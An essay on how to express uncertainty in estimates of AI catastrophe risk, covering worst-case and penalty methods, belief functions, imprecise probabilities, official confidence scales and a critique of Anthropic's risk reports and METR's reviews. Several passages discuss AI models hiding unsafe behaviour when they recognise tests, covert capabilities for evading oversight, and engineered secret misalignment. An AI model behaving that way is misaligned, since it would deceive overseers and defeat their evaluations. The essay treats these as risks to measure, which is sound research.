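It may be easier to work backwards from the decision than to choose a radius. If a regulator will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, the developer's estimate meets that limit as long as the radius is no more than 0.000039. By the formula above, supporting a radius that small would take about 50,000 system-years of data. The developer can publish this maximum radius and let readers judge whether its model is that accurate.

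### Penalties instead of a hard limit

A common objection is that worst-case reasoning is too cautious. The result depends only on the worst model in the set, however implausible it is compared with the nominal model. Kuhn and colleagues make this criticism of older robust methods, which plan for the worst outcome and ignore probabilities. Distributionally robust methods reduce the excess caution but don't eliminate it.

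*On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) estimates extreme events such as the wind speed that New York exceeds once in 1,000 years. Even a tiny Kullback-Leibler set around many common distributions contains models in which extreme losses are so likely that the average loss is infinite. Blanchet and Murthy consider such worst cases useless and propose a stricter family of distances with an adjustable setting. At one value of that setting, a nominal model in which very large losses become 10,000 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size has a worst case in which they become about 100 times rarer.

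Hansen and Sargent offer a different remedy, which they adapted from *robust control*. Control engineers use it to design systems, such as autopilots, that still work when the engineers' model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Instead of banning models beyond some radius, the decision maker charges a penalty for distance and looks for the model with the highest value of

expected loss − ξ × D,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the price of moving away from the nominal model. A high price means more trust in that model. If the only possible loss is an amount L, the solution is

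worst-case odds = nominal odds × e^(L / ξ).

The company from the earlier example has a 10% chance of losing $100 million and could eliminate this risk with a $12 million safeguard, which isn't worth buying on expected loss alone. If ξ is $62 million, the penalty version multiplies the odds of the loss by five, raising its probability to 36%. The expected loss becomes $35.7 million, and subtracting the penalty of $14.8 million leaves $20.9 million. This is more than the safeguard's price, so the company should buy it.

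With the same loss and ξ, the developer's 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 2,000. A fixed penalty multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, which a fixed radius does not do. If the company chose ξ so that 1 in 10,000 rose to 0.38%, as it did with the earlier set, then 10% would rise to 81%. An analyst who switches from a radius to a penalty therefore has to reset the amount of caution for each problem.

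The penalty also has to suit the size of the possible loss. If the loss were $1 billion and ξ stayed at $62 million, the odds would rise almost ten-million-fold, and a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 would become 99.9%. For a loss as large as human extinction, the formula can justify almost any precaution unless someone also raises ξ, and there is no agreed way to decide by how much. Using a penalty therefore addresses the objection that every model in a set counts equally, but doesn't determine how cautious to be.

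Hansen and Sargent recommend varying the penalty and watching how the worst case changes, rather than defending one value. They use two penalties, one for doubt about how much weight each model deserves and another for doubt about the models themselves. If varying the second penalty changes the worst case much more than varying the first, the decision maker should spend more effort checking the models' assumptions than comparing the models with each other.

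Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give this approach a foundation in decision theory. Their decision maker has several *structured models*, each with a scientific rationale, but suspects that none is correct. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues add a "protective belt" of *unstructured models*, which have no rationale of their own and serve only to represent possible errors. Only unstructured models carry a penalty, which grows with their distance from the nearest structured model.

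In the 1-in-10,000 case, the structured models might be yearly rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. A cautious person who trusts that one of the three is right will plan for 1 in 1,000. Adding a belt with the fivefold penalty from the company's example raises that to about 1 in 200. The increase allows for causes that none of the three models includes, but a belt with an entropy penalty still can't give any probability to an outcome that all three rule out.

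Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also distinguish choices on which the models agree from those that need extra caution. Suppose the company has two structured models, which put the chance of an incident at 1% and 19%. With the same penalty, avoiding the incident is worth about $2.4 million under the first model and $35 million under the second. The safeguard is therefore worth buying under both models at $2 million, but only under the second at $12 million. At the higher price, the company buys it only because the cautious rule uses the worse model.

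In experiments, many people prefer known odds. They tend to choose a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls over a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture. Kuhn and colleagues cite such findings in support of worst-case methods. The findings show that this caution is common, but not that a company or a government should adopt it.

### Worst-case sets and AI risk

Machine-learning researchers already use related methods to train AI systems. In *adversarial training*, for instance, they train a model on inputs altered to cause errors. But few published estimates of AI failure or catastrophe seem to put an ambiguity set around the stated probability.

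*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, whereas mainstream AI evaluation reports average performance. It says that a study doesn't meet this standard if it reports only the average result of its attacks on a model. An average can hide one kind of attack that always succeeds, and an attacker who discovers it will use only that.

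The paper also warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during evaluation, so passing a test could itself be a sign of deception. This is a particular problem for Kullback-Leibler sets, because their radius reflects how quickly observations would expose an error. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, 300 test results are no more informative about its behavior in use than three. A contamination share for the chance that the tests are uninformative would work better. That share doesn't shrink as the model passes more tests, and a developer can reduce it only with other evidence, such as signs of whether the model can tell a test from real use.

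## Ranges and belief functions in place of a single probability

A worst-case probability is only the top of a range. A report could give the whole range or describe the evidence behind it. Take the researcher whose 10% comes from even odds between a 1% risk if known methods can control very capable AI and a 19% risk if they can't. The researcher could report this in at least four ways.

| Form | What the researcher would write |
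|---|---|
| Distribution over probabilities | 1% or 19%, with equal odds |
| Range | 1% to 19% |
| Belief and Plausibility | Belief 1%, Plausibility 19% |
| Single number with its resilience | 10%, which a decisive experiment would move to 1% or 19% |

The range doesn't give a single probability, so a reader can't tell whether to bet as if the risk were 2% or 18%. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for weighing evidence, *Belief* is the weight of evidence for a claim, and *Plausibility* is one minus the weight of evidence against it. A researcher who reported a Belief of 1% and a Plausibility of 19% would be putting 1% of the weight on catastrophe, 81% against it, and 18% on neither.

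### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides this. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

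Lohn illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so the Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The probability based only on the faces already seen is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I]. For AI, C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe, and I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

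Ignorance counts neither for a claim nor against it. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence. An analyst can discount an expert who is 30% reliable in the same way, by multiplying C and N by 0.3 and assigning the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

Treating the developer in the 1-in-10,000 case as 95% reliable gives a Belief of about 1 in 10,500 and a Plausibility of about 5%. The same discount applied to the researcher's 10% gives a Belief of 9.5% and a Plausibility of 14.5%. Huber's contamination formula gives the same limits for a 5% doubt, so for a single expert the triplet is mostly a new set of names for the same range.

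### Combining two experts

The theory has more to add when experts disagree. Lohn imagines two who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If they are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the weights gives

both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so Plausibility is also 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32. Lohn also tries other readings of the same two experts:

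| What the rest of each expert's weight means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty in no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

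Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling here takes the geometric mean of the two experts' weights and rescales the results. It suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Many AI experts have read the same papers, so logarithmic pooling is probably the better choice for them.

Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Lohn explains that when two independent experts both provide evidence against catastrophe, their combined evidence should lower its probability further. Bayes' theorem gives the same result only if the experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they would have said 1%, both have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem gives 81%. Readers can't tell from the two stated numbers which starting point is right.

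Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one investigator assigns 99% to theft and 1% to sabotage as the cause of an incident, while another assigns 99% to a coding error and 1% to sabotage. Sabotage is the only cause both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

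Lohn admits that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that no rule is always best. Experts may also be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. Lohn mainly aims to make communication clearer, not to improve accuracy.

### Can skeptics and worried experts share a Belief?

In the *Roots of Disagreement* project, the skeptics began with a median of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could, mathematically, have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in their evidence against it and their ignorance. The example relies on the formula

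probability = C / (C + N),

which ignores I. The table compares it with another simple method, which splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

| | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] |
| Belief | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Plausibility | 50% | 99.9% |
| Probability from C / (C + N) | 0.1% | 25% |
| Probability from splitting ignorance equally | 25% | 50% |

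With an equal split, the two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of two instead of 250, and neither is close to the one the group stated. The triplets therefore reproduce the survey answers only if Lohn's formula describes how the experts think.

The formula assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the existing evidence. That is reasonable for a die if someone picked the three visible faces at random. For the concerned group, 0.2% of the weight determines how the formula divides the other 99.8%. Raising C from 0.0005 to 0.001, and reducing ignorance to match, would change the probability from 25% to 40%. The formula also gives a 100% probability of catastrophe for any expert who has slight evidence for it and none against, including both of Lohn's experts when the rest of their weight is ignorance.

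The researcher's Belief of 1% and Plausibility of 19% correspond to the triplet [0.01, 0.81, 0.18]. Lohn's formula converts this to 1.2%, while splitting the 0.18 equally gives the 10% that the researcher stated. A published triplet therefore needs the probability stated alongside it, and asking all three questions, as Lohn advises, would supply that probability.

Lohn doesn't claim that the groups really shared a Belief, and the reasons they gave suggest otherwise. Finding out would require asking them.

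### What Belief measures

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets Belief as a "probability of provability", the probability that the available evidence proves the claim. Pearl asks why anyone making a decision would want that instead of the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit needs to know how likely a part is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to rule out every other explanation. A regulator likewise needs to know how likely a severe incident is, and a low Belief in one may only mean that nobody has looked for evidence.

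Pearl also found simple states of knowledge that belief functions can't represent. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time, but nobody knows whether they are linked. Any one of the four combinations of heads and tails might be impossible, so each should have a Belief of zero. Heads and tails on each coin should still have a Belief of 50%. Meeting these conditions would take four separate weights of 50%, which add up to 200%, but the total has to be 100%.

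Pearl nevertheless praised belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarize what they have observed, but he considered the methods for basing decisions on those descriptions inadequate. *A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern, 2013) proposes a different updating rule meant to avoid many of the known problems. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (Fioretti, 2023) argues that an extended version of the theory can express the fear of events nobody has imagined, whereas probability theory covers only the possibilities a person has in mind. This would help with completeness uncertainty, although someone would still have to decide how much weight to give that fear.

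### Should a probability be a single number?

A range can represent the uncertainty in Pearl's coin example. If two safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the developer knows nothing about how their failures are related, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 1%. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is correct only if they fail independently. If a researcher multiplies two probabilities of 32% to get 10%, the range without assuming independence is 0 to 32%.

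The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of *imprecise probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual model as a committee in which each member holds one precise probability that the evidence allows. The range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest. For a coin that has landed heads in about half of many tosses, every member says 50%. For an untested coin, the members may say anything from 0 to 100%.

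The philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range. He considers a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to hold any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But suppose a person whose range for some event is 10% to 80% knows that someone will offer two bets, one straight after the other:

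- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is irrational. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, because Bet A is favorable below 60% and Bet B is favorable above 40%. The range extends below 40% and above 60%, so each bet looks good to some committee members and bad to others. Many decision rules for ranges therefore let the person refuse both.

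Elga rejects three obvious fixes. If the person bets at the midpoint, 45%, a ticket that pays $100 when the event happens is worth exactly $45 to them, which is as precise as the probability they refused to give. A second fix is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range to 60–80%, but by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat should make someone more confident that it will rain. The person could also plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A, but then they would have to treat Bet B differently because of an earlier choice that doesn't affect its payoffs.

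Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest, and show that it survives the argument. A person who has accepted Bet A will accept Bet B, because doing so guarantees $5. A person who has refused Bet A will also refuse Bet B, because its expected value could be as low as −$7.50. Someone who foresees this will accept Bet A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the rule survives, but added that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

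Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people who hold ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if no good decision rule existed, ranges could still describe beliefs correctly.

Someone who has to act on a published range still needs a rule for turning it into a decision. The company considering a $12 million safeguard, which pays for itself only if the risk is above 12%, can't decide from a range of 1% to 19% alone. It would buy the safeguard if it judged each option by its lowest expected value across the range, but not if it used the midpoint of 10%. Publishing only the range leaves the choice of rule to the reader, who knows less about the evidence than the researcher does.

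### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can also widen a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They then paint over the marks that distinguish heads from tails and toss the coin. Before you look, the probability of heads is 50%.

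Suppose the coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads should now equal your probability for the claim. If your probability for the claim is the whole range from 0 to 100%, your probability of heads widens to that range too. It also widens to that range if the negation lands facing up. White objects that if you know your range will widen however the coin lands, you should have the wide range already.

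AI tests could have this effect. Suppose the researcher's 10% is the chance that advanced AI will be uncontrollable. On one theory, controllable systems pass a test nine times in ten and uncontrollable ones pass one time in ten. A rival theory reverses these rates, because uncontrollable systems recognize the test and give perfect answers, while controllable ones make honest mistakes. If the researcher refuses to put any probability on the theories, the 10% becomes a range from 1.2% to 50% whether the system passes or fails. If the researcher instead gives the theories even odds, the probability stays at 10% after either result.

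Dilation seems less strange in a group. Several people who trust different theories might agree on 10% before the test and disagree after it, without any of them reasoning badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the two wide ranges hide different opinions, because the people who find a pass reassuring also find a failure alarming. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise under a much broader class of theories, so giving up ranges would not necessarily prevent them.

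The opposite problem is *belief inertia*, in which a range fails to narrow. If the researcher starts at 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence leaves the range there, because committee members who start at 0 or 100% never move and others start arbitrarily close to those values. Starting at 1% to 99% avoids this. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not then changes the range to about 9% to 99.9%, but the new lower end depends on the arbitrary choice of 1%. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers this a general problem for ranges that are supposed to reflect the evidence, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of ranges escapes it.

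Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, prefers belief functions partly because they avoid both dilation and inertia. Total ignorance is the triplet [0, 0, 1], and combining it with new evidence of [0.1, 0.3, 0.6] by Dempster's rule leaves the evidence unchanged at [0.1, 0.3, 0.6]. This result is an advantage over the widest range, but it doesn't answer Pearl's question about why a decision should depend on Belief.

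### Uncertainty about the range

Evidence too weak to justify a probability of exactly 10% also seems too weak to justify a range from exactly 1% to exactly 19%. Replacing each end of the range with its own range would create more ends to justify, and so on. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this the "uncertainty escalator" and recommends using a single probability instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A calculation of the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. In a report on AI risk, another layer is worth adding if it could change a decision. The company with the $12 million safeguard needs to know whether the upper end is nearer 11% or 19%, but has little use for a range around the 19%. Lyon (2017) suggests a compromise, a range with a best guess inside it, and presents evidence that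 this can make combined estimates more accurate.

Ranges are also hard to score. For single probabilities, an organizer can use a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report the probability they believe. Mathematicians have proved that no such rule with a single numerical score exists for imprecise probabilities such as ranges. A forecaster who says "0 to 100%" about every event will never be wrong, and there is no fully satisfactory way to penalize this.

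### One number and its resilience

Some forecasters therefore prefer to publish their best single estimate and say how far they expect it to move. They object to replacing 12% with "roughly 10%" or "unlikely" because this discards information without telling the reader how uncertain the estimate is. When researchers rounded past forecasts into seven broad bins, even mediocre forecasters' scores got worse. A bare range is also ambiguous. One person may use "5% to 20%" to mean where their estimate would probably end up after another week's work, while another may mean that the evidence supports no single figure.

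The researcher's estimate would be "between 1% and 19%" if stated as a range. The researcher could instead give a single probability and describe its resilience, meaning how much further evidence would be likely to change it: "My estimate is 10%. Another week of reading would probably move it by about one point. A decisive experiment on methods for controlling AI would move it to 1% or 19%, with equal odds." The second version gives the reader a figure to act on now and a reason to fund the experiment.

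A statement of resilience also makes it possible to check the estimate for consistency. As with cruxes, today's probability should equal the weighted average of the possible later ones. The chance that an estimate will rise at least tenfold can therefore be no more than one in ten. If the developer sees a 5% chance that an outside review would raise its yearly risk to 1 in 100, its present estimate must be at least

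0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000,

and a published 1 in 10,000 is too low. The researcher can consistently say 10% and still see up to an even chance of moving to 20%.

Forecasters can also write down how far they expect an estimate to move, and later compare this with how far it actually moved. They could build up a record of these comparisons long before anyone knew whether the catastrophe would happen, but it would measure how well they predict changes in their own opinions, not whether those opinions are right.

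The number may still mislead people. A listener may infer more expertise from "12%" than from "about 10%", and may forget the sentence about resilience. As in Pearl's example of the silent patient, an estimate can be resilient merely because no new evidence is coming. The researcher should therefore name the unanswered question about control methods even if nobody can run the experiment.

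## How official bodies and AI developers state their confidence

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and doctors often report conclusions that rest on uneven evidence. Their rules usually require them to state separately how likely an outcome is, or how large an effect is, and how well the evidence supports that judgment. Anthropic combines the two in a single word, such as "low", in its recent risk reports.

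### Words with percentages attached

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the standard for US analysts, now ties each likelihood phrase to a range of percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does the same but uses different ranges.

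| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest phrase on the scale | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The researcher's 10% would be "very unlikely" on either scale, but a 15% risk would be "very unlikely" only on the intelligence analysts' scale, ICD 203. Both scales work badly for the developer's published figure of 1 in 10,000. ICD 203 has no phrase for anything below 1%. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers the published figure, the 1 in 1,700 that allows for a 5% doubt about the argument, and the worst case of 1 in 270, which is nearly forty times the published figure.

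Both bodies treat confidence separately from probability. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between its sources as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which readers shouldn't interpret as probabilities. Authors may state a probability without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high, so a probability stated alone implies good evidence. The IPCC also tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

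Under ICD 203, the US directive on standards for intelligence analysis, analysts can't put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. A researcher following this rule would need separate sentences, such as "A catastrophe this century is very unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has tested the control methods on very capable AI."

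Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish three things that "low confidence" can describe, which are the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable people could hold, and how much new information might change the judgment. The third is close to resilience. In their experiments with national security professionals, each kind of confidence affected evaluations of high-stakes decisions differently. A decision maker can't tell from a single confidence level which kind is lacking, and only the third indicates whether waiting for more information would help.

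Doctors use the GRADE system to rate evidence about a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias. They can raise it for a large effect, for a larger effect at higher doses, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect. Because reviewers record their reasons, a reader can see what kind of study would improve the rating. Reviewers using GRADE would lower the rating of the developer's tests for indirectness if the test prompts differed from real use, and for imprecision if severe incidents were too rare to count.

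Risk scientists have a similar rating called *strength of knowledge*. Under Roger Flage and Terje Aven's criteria, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it accurately. It is weak if the assumptions greatly simplify reality, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well. The knowledge behind the researcher's 10% would be weak under these criteria.

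Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, applied these ideas to studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Only one of the 21 common measures they examined could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of results had no estimate of variability. They show why this matters using a legal rule of thumb that treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If two tools both average 85%, the one whose results vary more will fall below 80% more often. If the average is 75%, more variation makes an unfair result less likely.

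Wilson and colleagues stress that an assessment can be done well even when knowledge is weak. A careful team with little data may produce a better assessment than a team that has plenty of data but hides its assumptions. Wilson and colleagues also propose a standard report card for AI risks, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers.

### What readers make of the words

Defining a phrase doesn't ensure that readers use the definition. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". In 2014 Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought people's answers closer to the official meaning.

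In an experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) found that readers' interpretations matched the ICD 203 ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the probability phrases, and 66% of the time when the range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up made no substantial difference, so a definition at the back of a risk report is unlikely to help much.

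The same kind of misreading causes a larger relative error when the probability is smaller. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% overstates the researcher's 10% by a factor of 2.5, while someone who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 5% overstates the developer's 1 in 10,000 by a factor of 500.

Some organizations leave out uncertainty because they expect that stating it would make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words instead of numbers. The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, but they give some reason to expect that an AI developer could publish a range without losing much trust.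 A range that spans several orders of magnitude might worry people more.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from *misalignment*, where an AI system acts on aims its developer didn't intend, have risen in less than a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By April 2026 Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than" before. In August it changed the rating for high-stakes settings to "low".

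Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its arguments would probably still support a "very low" rating, but that it chose "low" because of its uncertainty.

This is a reasonable way to treat a small risk because, as with the 5% doubt about the developer's argument, less trust in a reassuring argument should raise the estimate even if the argument's result stays the same. But readers can't tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic thinks its models have become more dangerous or has become less sure that they are safe. More danger would call for better safeguards, and less certainty would call for better evidence. An IPCC author would have reported the two separately,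 perhaps by leaving the likelihood at "very low" and reducing the confidence from high to medium.

The size of the change is also unclear, because "low" and "very low" have no agreed probabilities. A move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 would fit the words as well as a move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The ratings also concern expected harm, which combines an outcome's likelihood and severity, so readers can't turn "low" into a probability without knowing how much harm Anthropic has in mind.

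Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page August edition, is more explicit about its reasoning than a one-word rating suggests. It divides the expected harm from misalignment into three parts:

total = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment.

The first part separately covers misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. For each kind, Anthropic considers roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail. It then argues qualitatively that enough of these factors are low.

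Probabilities stated in words are hard to multiply. If two probabilities in a chain are both "low", their product is 1 in 10,000 if "low" means 1%, but 1 in 100 if it means 10%.

It is also hard to judge how verbal claims support each other. Anthropic's third main claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". The four claims supporting it are weaker. Experience with earlier models and the alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately misaligned models and the details of the training process each make it "somewhat unlikely".

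Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and would move to 25% after hearing either "unlikely" argument alone and to 40% after hearing either "somewhat unlikely" one. The first kind of argument multiplies the odds by 1/3 and the second by 2/3. All four together give

1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/81,

or a probability of about 4.7%, which the IPCC would call "very unlikely". If the arguments all depended on one assumption, the combined result might be little better than the 25% from one of them.

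They do share an important assumption. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade oversight that would reveal their misbehavior. If that is wrong, a clean record for earlier models and good results in alignment tests become much weaker evidence. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, but readers can't tell how much this doubt contributed to the move to "low".

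### Harm through pathways nobody listed

The unlisted-pathways term represents completeness uncertainty. Anthropic deserves credit for including it separately in the calculation, since most estimates of AI risk leave it out. But Anthropic spends only about two pages on its seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", compared with about nine on its first. The main support for the seventh claim is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and arrived at eight pathways.

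That is weak evidence that a ninth pathway doesn't exist. The people who wrote the list are also judging whether it is complete, and they could not have discussed a pathway that none of them could imagine. None of the four limitations that Anthropic lists mentions a missing pathway. Their headings concern covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and misalignment that is harder to find in particular contexts.

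The three parts are added together, so a small unlisted term can make up most of a small total, as the theft route did in the 1-in-10,000 case. Some safeguards also work against routes nobody has listed. For example, limiting what a model can access reduces the harm it can do however it misbehaves. This supports a low unlisted term better than a long list does, although it covers only routes that depend on that access.

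A company could also test its list by asking a separate team to write one without seeing the original. Suppose each team lists eight pathways and four appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, so its eight may be about half of all pathways, which would put the total at about 16. The teams have listed 12 between them, so about four would be missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if the teams think independently and all pathways are equally easy to imagine. Teams with similar training tend to miss the same pathways, so the estimate of how many are missing is usually too low.

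Anthropic gives even less space to deliberately engineered misalignment, in which someone trains a model to misbehave in secret. It argues that few people would want to do this and that it would be hard to do undetected. The argument about motives needs evidence about people, which tests of a model can't provide.

Anthropic also had Claude, its own AI model, review the misalignment assessment. Claude could catch errors of logic or gaps in the list. But if Claude were hiding something, which is the scenario that matters most, its review would be least useful as evidence that it is safe.

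The blogger Mowshowitz found the August edition moderately reassuring in a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have kept to itself. A confidence rating should take that openness into account as evidence about the company's honesty, but an honest company can still leave a pathway off its list.

### What METR accepted and disputed

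METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. It has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's risk rating but disputed the argument for it.

The clearest case is METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people were using the model. METR found that the survey was small, had badly framed questions with coarse answer options, and gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed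 because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In Ord and colleagues' terms, the argument was unsound but its conclusion was probably still true. METR's outside evidence supported a low risk estimate even if Anthropic's argument failed, which is the case the second term of their formula covers. Two months earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had similarly agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, while calling several of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Like incident-free years for the developer's system, such a record mostly rules out frequent failures. It is weaker evidence about rare failures or about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

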